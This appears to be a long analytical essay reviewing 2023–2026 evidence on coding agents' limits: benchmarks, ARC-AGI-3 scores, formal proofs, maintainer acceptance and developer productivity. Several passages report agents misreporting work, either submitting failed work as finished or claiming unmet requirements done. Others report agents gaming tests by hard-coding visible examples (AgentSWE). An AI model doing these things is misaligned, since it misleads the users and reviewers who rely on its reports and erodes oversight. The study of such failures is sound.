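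Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer of the new tasks when they started from their own earlier work than when they started from the developers' version. If all the earlier tests also had to pass, the gap was 14 points. In one case, an agent wrote faulty code for reading a file of changes, then reused the faulty logic in the next task. It had solved that task when it started from the developers' version.

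The inherited code already failed earlier tests in 68% of cases, and only 1.9% of those ended with everything passing. When the inherited code passed its tests and hadn't already solved the next task, agents did 2.7 points better on their own code than on the developers', a difference that could be due to chance. None of the code-quality measures Pan and colleagues tried predicted when an agent's own code would make the next task fail.

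Broken starting points were much more common in SWE-Maintain than in BOBA-Bench, largely because the agents failed more requests to begin with. Most solved only about half of the first tasks. The two benchmarks used different models and different instructions, which typically had 24 words in SWE-Maintain and nearly 500 in BOBA-Bench. How often mistakes pile up therefore depends partly on how fully people describe what they want.

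*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favourable result from its benchmark, CodeThread. Patel and colleagues removed working functions from projects in four existing benchmarks and had an agent rewrite them. They kept only versions that passed the existing tests but did not already solve the benchmark's original task. An agent then attempted that task on either the rewritten code or the developers' code.

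Agents did worse on the rewritten code in 12 of 16 model-benchmark combinations. The average gap was about 4 percentage points, and the largest was 13.1, for GLM 4.7 on larger, professional projects. So code that passes its tests can still make the next task harder. This conflicts with the results of SWE-Maintain and, for most models, those of BOBA-Bench.

Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of models and projects. Patel and colleagues used older models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and ran each combination only once per task. GPT-5 showed almost no gap on the two largest benchmarks. The projects Patel and colleagues used are generally larger than those in the other two studies, so the tests may cover less of the behaviour that later work depends on. Discarding rewritten code that had already solved the next task may also have removed some of the agents' best work, although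 Pan and colleagues found such cases were rare.

The three studies agree more closely on the cause. Standard measures of complexity didn't explain the gap in CodeThread either. Failures were more likely when the agent's version checked its inputs or handled errors differently from the original, for example by returning an empty value where the developers' code would have reported an error. Such changes also break earlier behaviour, but in ways the existing tests didn't cover. They explain only some of the failures. When the agent had made such a change and the next task failed, a model acting as judge could trace the failed test to that change in only about a fifth of cases.

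None of these experiments goes beyond 20 requests, and in all of them an agent does the later work. Untidy code could still become a problem over hundreds of changes, or for a person who has to read it.

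## Which supposed fundamental limits have fallen, and which failures remain?

The three Opus models in BOBA-Bench came out within four months, a short time to expect a limit to fall. Researchers named several candidate limits in 2023, and another in March 2026, before anyone knew how later models would do. Whether those limits have held is fairer evidence than the fate of limits chosen with hindsight.

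### Whole repositories and invented functions

*SWE-bench* (2023) introduced a benchmark of 2,294 real issues from Python projects. The best model tested, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of them, and the paper concluded that models could resolve only the simplest issues. In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 solved about 81% of SWE-bench Verified.

Claude 2 solved about 45 issues, so models went from sometimes solving simple issues to usually solving them. Their success rate on harder issues started much closer to zero. *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025) sorted issues by difficulty and programming language. In one set-up, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 62% of easy issues in its best language, but no more than 9% of hard issues in any language, and none in two languages. Those zeros could easily be bad luck, since the model made one attempt at each of only a few dozen issues.

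The 2023 paper stressed that many issues need coordinated changes to several files. The typical BOBA-Bench request involves three files, and models completed about 95% of single requests on correct code. Those projects are small, but having to change several files no longer stops the models by itself. Harnesses account for part of the improvement, since Claude 2 had to write each fix in a single reply, whereas later agents could run their code and revise it.

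Harnesses probably also explain much of why invented functions and libraries, a common complaint about early coding models, now appear less often in submitted code. Karpathy's remark that simple mistakes had given way to conceptual ones suggests that models also invent less than they did, though this is one user's impression. But a model that still invents functions might rarely submit one, because running the code produces an error message that names the missing function, and the agents in LH-Bench repaired more than 85% of errors when the message was that clear. Running the code may not expose an invented library, because its name will install without an error if a stranger has published a package under it.

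### Long calculations

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri and colleagues, 2023) includes a proof about long multiplication, in which one multiplies an m-digit number by each digit of an n-digit number, shifts the n partial products and adds them up. If a model gets each partial product wrong with some fixed probability, independently of the others, and always does the final addition correctly, its chance of a wrong answer approaches 100% as n grows. Errors in the partial products could cancel out in the sum, but the chance of that is below 10^m × 0.1^n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows.

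This holds for every ε above zero, so no future model can overturn it. A better model only lowers ε, so the failures begin at longer numbers, just as a lower error rate per step allows longer jobs.

The running-total experiments by Sinha and colleagues are consistent with this. DeepSeek-V3 without reasoning made an error on at least 3.7% of additions, so it would complete a chain of 100 about 2% of the time at best. GPT-5's error rate of about 0.01% implies that it would complete the same chain 99% of the time. The theorem remains true despite this improvement. A coding agent can also avoid the problem by writing a short program to do the multiplication, since a computer's arithmetic has an ε of practically zero.

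Mathematical proofs are a more demanding kind of composition, because one false step can invalidate the argument. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. If that proof is correct, it is hard to reconcile with a general inability to combine many steps.

### Correcting oneself without help

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested what they called *intrinsic self-correction*, where a model revises its answer without outside information. The models struggled to improve their answers and sometimes made them worse.

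Of the limits named in 2023, this one has held up best. The models that reviewed finished code in BOBA-Bench did little better than chance, even though they could run tests, which is more help than Huang and colleagues allowed. The newer Opus models improved, but only from rarely right to sometimes right. Code review differs from the reasoning problems in the 2023 paper, so the results are only roughly comparable.

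### Learning an unfamiliar game

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduced the clearest recent test of a supposed limit. The test consists of 135 small turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. Players must work out for themselves what the controls do, what the rules are and how to win. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished it the first time they saw it. Developers can see 25 of the games, and the scores below come from 55 that they can't.

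A model earns (h/a)² for each level it completes, where h is the number of actions a person needs and a is the number the model took. Later levels count for more. The foundation ends an attempt at five times the human number of actions, so any completed level earns at least 4%. Without this cutoff, a model that took ten times as many actions as a person would earn only 1%, which could make a clumsy player look like one that can't play at all. Opus 4.6 had the best score in March, 0.5%, so it can't have completed more than about an eighth of the levels, counted by weight.

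By September, models could finish nearly all of them. The table combines scores from ARC Prize's *Results* and Faisal's report.

| Model | Date (2026) | Standard harness | Developer's own settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
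| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

In July, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called that model's score of 7.8% "scandalous" for a system that could refute mathematical conjectures. Less than two months later, OpenAI's next flagship scored eight times as high.

Some of the older models' failures look like real inability. In one game, Opus 4.7 started over 17 times and never identified which object it controlled, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) lists five public games that Opus 5 was the first model to complete. GPT-6 Astra then used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports. This result surprised ARC Prize, which had expected models to need far more exploration than people even once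 they could finish the games.

The improvement hasn't reached every model. In November, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 82% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier benchmark of static puzzles, but under 3% on ARC-AGI-3. A model can therefore do well on the older puzzles without matching the larger models' gains.

### How much came from the harness?

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the model could keep its private reasoning between moves and summarise old messages. The standard harness had discarded that reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters. With the two changes, the model also completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had passed the first.

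So part of the supposed limit came from the agent repeatedly losing what it had worked out. Astra's results suggest the same. In the standard harness, it scored 35.2% with private reasoning turned off and only 17.5% with a small amount turned on. One likely explanation is that, without private reasoning, the model wrote more of its thinking in the visible notes, which the harness preserved. With OpenAI's own settings, Astra scored at least 96.7% however much it reasoned.

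The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* draws a stronger conclusion than these results allow, because both the model and the harness had been limiting the score. With nearly the same settings, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3%, even on the public games, which are easier than the hidden ones. Without those settings, the score still rose from 7.8% to 62.7% between the two models.

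A harness can also contain the solution. Researchers who had seen three of the public games built harnesses for them, and the foundation then tried these on the rest. One raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another. The 97.1% shows that the model could read the screen and carry out a good strategy, but not that it could have found that strategy itself. François Chollet, who devised the ARC tests, rules out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepts general settings available to every customer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 99.9% with settings of the kind he accepts.

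### How much came from practice?

Developers could also have trained their models on large numbers of similar games. The foundation suspects that something like this happened with its two earlier benchmarks. When it tested Gemini 3, the model's reasoning used the benchmark's numbering of colours, which the instructions had not mentioned.

Specialised training can greatly raise a model's scores even if the model has little general ability. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters, tiny by current standards, scored 36% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. In the foundation's ARC-AGI-3 competition, the winning team reached 73% with a system that can run offline. GPT-6.2 Astra scored slightly less in the standard harness, but on different games.

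Most of the rules in the hidden games don't appear in the public ones, so memorising the public games would help little. Practising on thousands of invented games might help a lot, but no one can tell from a score whether a developer did that. OpenAI was studying the benchmark closely five weeks before it released Astra, though this doesn't show how it trained the model.

The cleanest evidence would come from models that were finished before the test existed. The models of March 2026 were finished before ARC-AGI-3 existed, and they failed it. The foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, and the first scores will show how far the current models' ability to explore carries over to a new test. For now, the best models seem to have overcome a limit in small, deterministic games with fixed goals. These games don't test whether the same ability helps a coding agent in a company's undocumented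 software.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a certain property, while a small trusted program checks every step of the proof. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) notes that this has historically taken experts years, which made it impractical for most software. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, written when Claude Code was new, found that the tool could complete many complex proof steps alone but still needed a human "project manager".

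By October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem had used Claude to write proofs about code from 123 open-source libraries. They began with fuzz tests, which feed a library huge numbers of semi-random inputs to see whether it crashes, but can try only some of the possible inputs. Anthropic and Theorem turned the tests into formal statements about all inputs under 64 MB, and Claude proved that the compiled test programs would exit without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs covered 239 tests (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026).

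The proofs come to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). In the process, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One bug in libexpat, a library for reading XML, let certain inputs overflow the memory set aside for them.

If Claude had written all those lines without any checking, it would have needed an error rate below one in 260 million lines for an even chance of making no errors. It didn't need to be that accurate because the checker rejected every faulty step and Claude could try again. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) had expected proofs to be an ideal job for language models for this reason, since "it doesn't matter if they hallucinate nonsense" when a checker will catch it. A model that often fails can therefore still produce work with no undetected errors,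 at least for the property proved.

This is one of the strongest cases for a real change in what agents can do. Earlier agents could not have finished such a project alone, and few people would have paid experts to do it. But Claude could already do many of the individual steps, so the advance may mostly be that it did them more reliably and for longer, with perfect feedback at each one. Calculating a success rate would also require knowing how many libraries Claude attempted, not just how many it finished.

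A library can satisfy the proved property and still return a wrong answer without crashing, or have a bug in code that the fuzz tests never reach. The proofs also rely on a model of the RISC-V processor and Linux, and real machines could differ from it.

### Which kinds of error are left?

The table compares the labelled failures from BOBA-Bench with a rough estimate of what they would be if every kind of error had fallen by the same proportion. Opus 5.5 failed about a third as many requests as Opus 4.8, so the third column divides Opus 4.8's errors by three.

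| Kind of failure | Opus 4.8 | Expected from an equal fall | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out part of the request | 148 | 49 | 21 |
| Correct code that the program never reaches | 78 | 26 | 9 |
| Wrong logic | 64 | 21 | 21 |
| Broke existing behaviour | 155 | 52 | 73 |
| Suspected fault in the test or request | 169 | 56 | 94 |

The last two rows' share of failures rose from 46% for Opus 4.8 to 71% for Opus 5.5. Misread requirements are hard to distinguish from failures in the last row, because a misreading and an ambiguous request can produce the same code.

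The table has no row for syntax errors or invented functions. Most of them would probably be counted among the other failures, of which there were about 90 for Opus 4.8 and 20 for Opus 5.5, so few can have remained in submitted work. False reports of completion fell by exactly as much as failures overall, because the agent had submitted every failed piece of work as finished.

The model that labelled these failures will have mislabelled some of them. Random errors would move failures between categories and make the categories' rates of decline look more alike than they were, so the mix of failures could have changed more than the table suggests. A consistent bias would be more serious. A better model's failures tend to look more reasonable, which might lead the labeller to attribute them to the request instead. If so, the last row has fallen further than it appears, and some other row has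 fallen less. To rule this out, people would have to label a sample without knowing which model wrote the code.

ARC Prize, the foundation behind ARC-AGI-3, examined a smaller set of errors more carefully in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, which covers 160 recorded runs. Staff wrote out a correct strategy for each game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand. They found that the models often identified what an action did without working out the rule behind it, and misidentified new games as familiar ones such as Tetris or Breakout. The models could also win a level despite misinterpreting the game. Opus 4.7 cleared the first level of one game in 37 actions on the mistaken assumption that a click teleported its character. The run later failed because of this assumption, since the second level required pushing objects.

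Opus 4.8 then failed in a way the foundation described as new. It cleared three levels of another game, then spent about 490 actions on the fourth going through five theories that contradicted each other. Opus 4.7 had never got far enough to fail that way. This looks more like the same weakness appearing later in the game, where simpler rules no longer worked, than a new kind of error.

Some failures that users blame on a model come from the harness, the software around it. In *Why Are Coding Agents So Dumb?*, Lynch (2026) recalls that in early 2025 his agent often declared a task finished when it had barely begun. In October 2026 he gave an agent a long job to do overnight, and it stopped after two minutes to ask what to call a branch of the code. Lynch thinks models have improved a great deal while harnesses have stayed poor. This is one developer's experience, but a stronger model or a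 lower error rate would not necessarily have kept that agent working.

### Was any of it ever fundamental?

A sceptic can argue that none of the fallen limits was ever fundamental, and the original papers often support this. The SWE-bench paper reported a low score but did not call the task impossible. Huang and colleagues put "Yet" in their title. Dziri and colleagues' theorem is about ever longer problems, and it remains true. The ARC-AGI-3 paper calls the gap between models and people "definitionally a moving target".

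The response is empty, though, if the only evidence that a limit is fundamental is that no model has got past it. To avoid that, the sceptic would have to specify in advance the tasks, the harness, the preparation and number of attempts allowed, and the score that would prove the prediction wrong. The ARC Prize Foundation came close to doing so. It defined what beating ARC-AGI-3 would mean, tested people first, and admitted in September that its expectation about efficiency had been wrong.

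Even then, the outcome depends on the test rules. In March the foundation ruled out special harnesses for official scores, and no model has reached 100% in the standard harness. The foundation later agreed to also report results with developers' general settings, and by that measure GPT-6.2 Astra has fully matched people. The change was reasonable because the standard harness was discarding the model's own work, but if a prediction leaves such details open, people can defend it after almost any result.

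A prediction is also easier to refute if it gives a reason for the limit. The ARC-AGI-3 paper's reason is that models can automate a field only if they know enough about it and can get exact feedback on whether an answer is right. The proofs for 123 libraries fit this explanation well, as does METR's finding that models produced no useful designs when asked to invent new evaluations, a task no program can grade. The games fit less well because they were meant to require almost no prior knowledge, although completing a level does give clear feedback. If models began to do well at unfamiliar work that only people can judge, without training on similar tasks, the explanation would be wrong, even if the old limit were then called superficial.

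Those who think models only fail less often face the same difficulty, since they can always ask for more attempts. They too could commit to a number of attempts in advance. For example, someone could take many tasks that a new model nearly always completes, check the tasks for faults, and give an old model 1,000 attempts at each in the same harness. If the old model solved most of them at least once, the new one would only be failing less often. If the old model solved hardly any, the next test would be to give it the steps of each task separately.

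## Do the gains hold up in real software work?

Even an experiment like that would use tasks that a program can grade. An agent can score well on such tasks and still be little help in a company. The answers may have been in its training data, or it may pass the tests with code that a colleague would send back. Benchmark tasks are also better defined than most real ones. They start from a written description and end when the tests pass, whereas programmers often have to ask other people before they know what to build.

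### Memorised answers and faulty tests

OpenAI no longer uses SWE-bench Verified, partly because models such as GPT-5.2 seem to have been trained on its fixes. Memorisation can look exactly like overcoming a limit, since a model trained on a fix may pass every time on a task that an older model always failed.

Newly written tasks avoid this problem. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* describes DeepSWE, a benchmark of new problems set in existing projects. Its solutions need about 5.5 times as much code as those in SWE-Bench Pro, a revision of SWE-bench. GPT-5.5 solved 70% of the problems and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 58%, while Gemini 3 Flash solved only 5%. The first two models can therefore do much more than repeat fixes they have seen.

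Faulty tests usually lower scores. One SWE-bench Verified task describes a single bug in a function of the mathematics library SymPy, but its tests come from a change that fixed three bugs. According to OpenAI, models often fixed the described bug but failed the tests for the other two. In a later audit, OpenAI explained that developers write such tests to check one specific change, so the tests can reject other correct solutions.

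These flaws make recent progress hard to interpret. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI's first audit. That audit found serious flaws in about 16% of the benchmark's tasks. If models could pass none of those tasks, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The rise from Claude Sonnet 4.5's 77% to Opus 4.5's 81% would mean that the failure rate on the sound tasks fell from about 8% to 3%.

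The research organisation Epoch AI puts the share of flawed tasks lower, at 5% to 10%. At 10%, failures on the sound tasks would have fallen only from about 14% to 10%. Memorisation may also have helped models pass some flawed tasks, which would make both calculations too favourable. The four-point gain could therefore be modest or large.

### What maintainers would accept

Code that passes good tests may still not be ready to use. METR (2025) compared automatic scoring with its own code review on 18 tasks, for which human developers had changed more than 500 lines on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests about 38% of the time, but METR judged none of the model's work ready to merge into the project. Even the solutions that passed needed 20 to 30 minutes of human work to fix problems such as poor test coverage and untidy code.

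For its larger study, METR (2026) recruited four maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects. They reviewed 296 AI-written fixes covering 95 tasks and 47 human fixes that the projects had already merged, without knowing who or what had written each one. They accepted only 68% of the human fixes, so METR divided every model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with a 34% acceptance rate, for example, would score half the human level. Even after this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below their test scores.

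The reasons for rejection changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more fixes that passed without solving the problem. Opus 4 hardly raised the share of acceptable fixes, but many more of its failures were only about code quality, whereas 3.7's fixes had failed the tests. Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on code quality. So agents' mistakes became less serious even when the share of acceptable fixes barely rose, which neither a test score nor a merge rate would show.

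It is less clear whether the gap between test scores and maintainer acceptance was growing. Acceptance rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but the standard error was 5.5 points. When METR included only models that were the best at their release, the difference shrank to 4 points, with a standard error of 12. METR roughly estimated that Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes when success meant passing tests and 8 minutes when it meant acceptance by maintainers. If that ratio stays the same, both horizons grow at the same percentage rate, and the benchmark overstates ability but not its rate of improvement.

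METR asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents, but the agents couldn't revise their work. The more recent benchmark *sudo L7* (2026) also tests more than whether code works. An agent can fail for not mentioning a risk or for overstating what it has done. The strongest agents pass about half of their attempts.

### A simulated software company

*SWE-CoWork* (Lei et al., 2026) tested agents on work for which they were not given a complete description. Each of the 101 assignments puts an agent in a simulated company with 26 colleagues played by a language model. According to *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026), the agent gets an introduction of about 200 words and eight hours to find out what is needed, build it and write a handover note. On average, the requirements are spread across six colleagues, and the reference solution adds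 nearly 3,000 lines across 60 files.

| Model | New tests passed | Assignments completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.9% | 8 of 101 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.8% | 7 of 101 |
| Seed Evolving | 39.1% | 1 of 101 |

An assignment counts as complete only if every test passes, so a large gap between the two columns is expected. The next table shows how large the gap would be if every assignment had the same number of independent parts. It uses GPT-6 Astra's 63% and the 79% that the model reached when Lei and colleagues gave it all the requirements at the start.

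| Parts per assignment | All parts right at 63% each | All parts right at 79% each |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 49% |
| 5 | 10% | 31% |
| 10 | 1% | 9% |
| 20 | 0.01% | 0.9% |

Most assignments seem to have many more than six parts, so even a 79% success rate on each part leaves almost no chance of completing them, while a handful are small or easy enough for GPT-6 Astra to complete with or without all the requirements. Between five and six parts per assignment would also give the model's completion rate of 8%, but having all the requirements should then have raised that rate to about 28%, and the model still completed exactly eight assignments.

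Missing information therefore explains part of the shortfall in tests but none of the shortfall in completed assignments. GPT-6 Astra failed 37% of the tests when it had to gather the requirements itself and 21% when it was given all of them, so about two-fifths of its failures came from not knowing what to build. If each assignment had 20 parts, an agent would need to get each part right about 97% of the time to complete half of its assignments.

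But the all-or-nothing rule doesn't explain why 21% of tests failed. In BOBA-Bench, the agents that Cuadron and Gupta tested completed about 95% of single requests on correct code. Those requests typically required about 70 lines, so an assignment in SWE-CoWork is roughly 40 times as large. If an assignment were simply 40 such requests in a row, an agent that completes 95% of requests would complete 13% of assignments, close to the real figure, but it would also pass about 95% of the tests instead of 79%. Something about these assignments makes the individual parts harder, possibly the amount to keep track of, the projects themselves, or tests that depend on details the requirements leave open.

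Opus 5.5 repeatedly failed to do things that it could often do. It sent 93% of its first questions to the right colleague but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. When a colleague asked it to wait, it followed up in about two-thirds of 450 cases but never did in the other 153. Of the 826 requirements it reported as finished, 255 failed their tests. Where Lei and colleagues could trace a failed test to a requirement, the agent knew about that requirement more than half the time.

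These look more like unreliable habits than missing abilities. DeepSeek V4 Pro comes closer to a limit, because it averaged zero messages and learned only about 2% of what colleagues knew, but a harness that prompted it to ask questions might change that. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, classified the agents' behaviour, and Lei and colleagues call the links they found between behaviour and results exploratory.

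Other benchmarks support the finding that complete requirements help less than one might hope. In *Take It From Here* (2026), agents take over a project with a long history of earlier conversations. They delivered everything in 5% of cases when they had to work out the current requirements from that history, and in 8% when they were given the correct requirements. The projects nearly always still built, and earlier features usually kept working, but the tests of the new request passed only 9% of the time. In *SWE-Clar* (2026), which is based on freelance jobs, asking the client questions helped, but gave only part of the improvement that complete requirements would have.

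The gap between partial and complete success is also large when agents don't have to consult anyone. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (Faisal, 2026) reports that agents building payment systems for a Stripe benchmark scored 78.1% on average but passed every check in only 29.4% of runs. An agent with a 78% chance of passing each of five independent checks would pass all five about 29% of the time.

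*ORGWorld* (December 2026) provides evidence that the newest models can do much better at work that depends on colleagues. It simulates 56 nine-hour workdays in different companies, each with 15 colleagues and a project that the agent can't finish without them. A day counts as completed only if the agent meets every responsibility and does nothing prohibited. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models stayed below 20%. The simulated work is mostly office work, so these results don't contradict SWE-CoWork, but they do count against the idea that models are generally unable to follow up with people over a day.

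### Agents that pass the examples and fail the job

Visible tests can mislead an agent as well as its user. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build or improve other AI agents for jobs such as translating scientific PDFs. In most tasks, the agent gets a written requirement and two example cases it can use to test its work as it goes. A separate model then marks the finished product on six hidden cases, which cover parts of the requirement that the examples leave out.

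In 11 runs, agents building software from scratch finished with at least 90 out of 100 on the examples, but their software averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases. One agent had written the two examples directly into its code. When Wang, Qian and colleagues repeated all ten building tasks with a looser time limit for each case, the averages were 70.3 on the examples and 31.5 on the hidden cases.

Fitting the examples too closely explains only part of this gap, because the hidden cases also test more of the requirement. Another group of tasks gives better evidence of overfitting because its visible and hidden cases came from the same pool. Agents had to raise the score of an existing product, and scores rose by 13.1 points on the visible cases and 1.8 on the hidden ones. In one run, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote special instructions for the kinds of task it could see, gaining 59.4 points on those and losing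 15.1 on the rest. Part of the difference between visible and hidden gains is probably luck, since the benchmark keeps each agent's best version on the visible cases, and the best of several noisy scores tends to be too high.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5 in three attempts to add features to the same tutoring program, so it could evidently do most of the job, but not reliably. For many other tasks, there is no such evidence that models can do better than a low score suggests. In the main comparison, 20 of the 50 attempts to build an agent from scratch scored zero. However, those attempts were not repeated, and the comparison left out the strongest models of autumn 2026.

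Wang, Qian and colleagues also found that reading the code didn't reveal which products worked. Excluding the weakest model's products, those that scored zero on the hidden cases averaged 44.2 for code quality, compared with 45.8 for the others. A reviewer who reads an agent's code without running it on new cases could therefore easily approve a product that doesn't work.

### Are developers faster?

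None of these benchmarks measures whether people get more done. In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and AI was randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. The developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but afterwards they believed it had sped them up. METR notes that the best models of the time could already resolve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified issues on their own.

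The two results are compatible. In the earlier delegation example, an agent that completed 37% of its jobs made its user 20% slower, because checking and cleaning up took time. The trial therefore doesn't show that the models lacked an ability that later ones gained. With a lower failure rate or quicker checking, the same kind of help could save time.

METR's February 2026 update suggests this may have happened. In a new trial with newer tools, developers from the original study took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, though both results were compatible with no effect. METR thought the real benefit was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and others held back the tasks where they expected AI to help most. METR set out to change the trial's design.

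Older trials of simpler tools found that AI helped developers, whereas METR's first trial found that it slowed them down. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Developers with access to an assistant that suggests code as they type completed 26% more tasks, with a standard error of 10 percentage points. This study measured the number of tasks completed, while METR measured the time each task took, and METR's developers knew their projects unusually well. The benefit of AI evidently depends on more than the quality of the model.

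### More code than releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar ones who hadn't, and counted their commits, which are saved sets of changes. Tools that complete code as people type raised commits by 40%. Adding coding agents that work alongside a person brought the total rise to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%.

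Commits rose most when people began using interactive agents, a change in tools as much as in models. Less of the extra work reached users. MIT Sloan reports 50% more projects and 30% more releases, while Quartz (2026), covering the same study, reports that the latest tools produced 741% more lines of code and 20% more releases. Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps in app stores but no increase in total use.

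Demirer and colleagues attribute the small rise in releases to the human work between writing code and releasing it. The small rise doesn't mean that most of the extra code was bad. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, so more of one makes up for very little of the other. As a rough illustration, if a 180% rise in coding produces 30% more releases, the standard formula with that elasticity implies that even unlimited coding would raise releases by only about 33% if people did no more of the remaining work. Release counts are therefore a poor test of whether models are overcoming fundamental limits or only failing less often. A model could overcome a real limit in programming and hardly change the number of releases, while a drop in failures could matter more if it let people spend less time on checking.

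### Who catches the mistakes?

A company's records can also make agents look more reliable than they are, because people stop some of the failures before anyone counts them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests, or proposed code changes, per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise. By the end, agents wrote about 90% of the pull requests. The company merged AI-written changes as often as others, after adjustment for author, month and size.

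Meanwhile, human review did not keep up with the number of pull requests, which grew to 3.1 times its early 2025 level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, so the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The share with an automated review rose from 19% to 84%. People also approved twice as many changes without comment.

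A steady reversal rate is reassuring, but it measures the combined performance of agents, programmers and reviewers. Suppose an agent gets 20% of changes wrong and checks stop nine in ten of those. Then 2% of its changes are wrong and still get merged. If the agent gets only 10% wrong but checks stop only eight in ten, the figure is still 2%. So the agents at this company could have become much more reliable without any effect on the reversal rate, or automated review could have made up for the missing human review while the agents stayed the same.

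Developers also often fix a bug with another change instead of undoing the original, so some failures never become reversals. AI-written changes took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review and received about 9% more comments, so reviewers may have been fixing work that would otherwise have counted as a failure. This makes the result hard to compare with BOBA-Bench, where nobody corrects the agent between requests.

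The company may not be the only one reviewing less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 2,135 open-source AI projects. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no detectable use of AI. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with detectable use, but this gap disappeared when the analysis weighted contributors differently. The review rate for "fleet operators", the paper's term for a group whose work shows heavy automation, fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. If their agents still submit wrong work as finished, users are more likely than reviewers to discover it.

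## How do forecasts depend on the answer?

A company that wants agents to work without review needs a much higher success rate than one whose programmers check everything, so forecasts for the first company depend much more on how agents fail. Pranay Mahendrakar's preprint *Three hazards under one horizon* (October 2026), which Zhao cites, compares three accounts of failure: a constant hazard rate, steps that become less reliable during a run, and METR's log-logistic curve. Mahendrakar argues that the choice of account barely affects the trend in 50% horizons but affects every forecast for high success rates.

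METR has many results near the 50% mark, so any well-fitted curve passes close to them. But nobody has measured a 99% horizon on long tasks, so forecasters have to infer it from the curve's shape.

### When could an agent be trusted with a day's work?

Suppose that an agent has a 50% horizon of 12 hours, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Suppose also that the horizon at every success rate doubles every 4.3 months, the pace that Jonas Moss found in METR's data. A horizon then reaches a target length in

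4.3 months × log₂(target length / current length)

The 50% horizon would reach 100 hours in about 13 months, whatever the curve's shape, but the forecast for the 99% horizon depends on that shape. The 99% horizon is now about 10 minutes if the hazard rate is constant, or about 37 seconds on the Weibull curve with k at 0.6. Reaching eight hours takes 5.6 doublings (24 months) from 10 minutes and 9.6 doublings (41 months) from 37 seconds. Counting from February 2026, the agent could do a day's work with 99% reliability in February 2028 if the hazard rate is constant, or in July 2029 on the Weibull curve.

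| Success rate on eight-hour tasks | Months needed, constant hazard | Months needed, Weibull with k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 | 9 |
| 90% | 9 | 17 |
| 99% | 24 | 41 |
| 99.9% | 38 | 65 |

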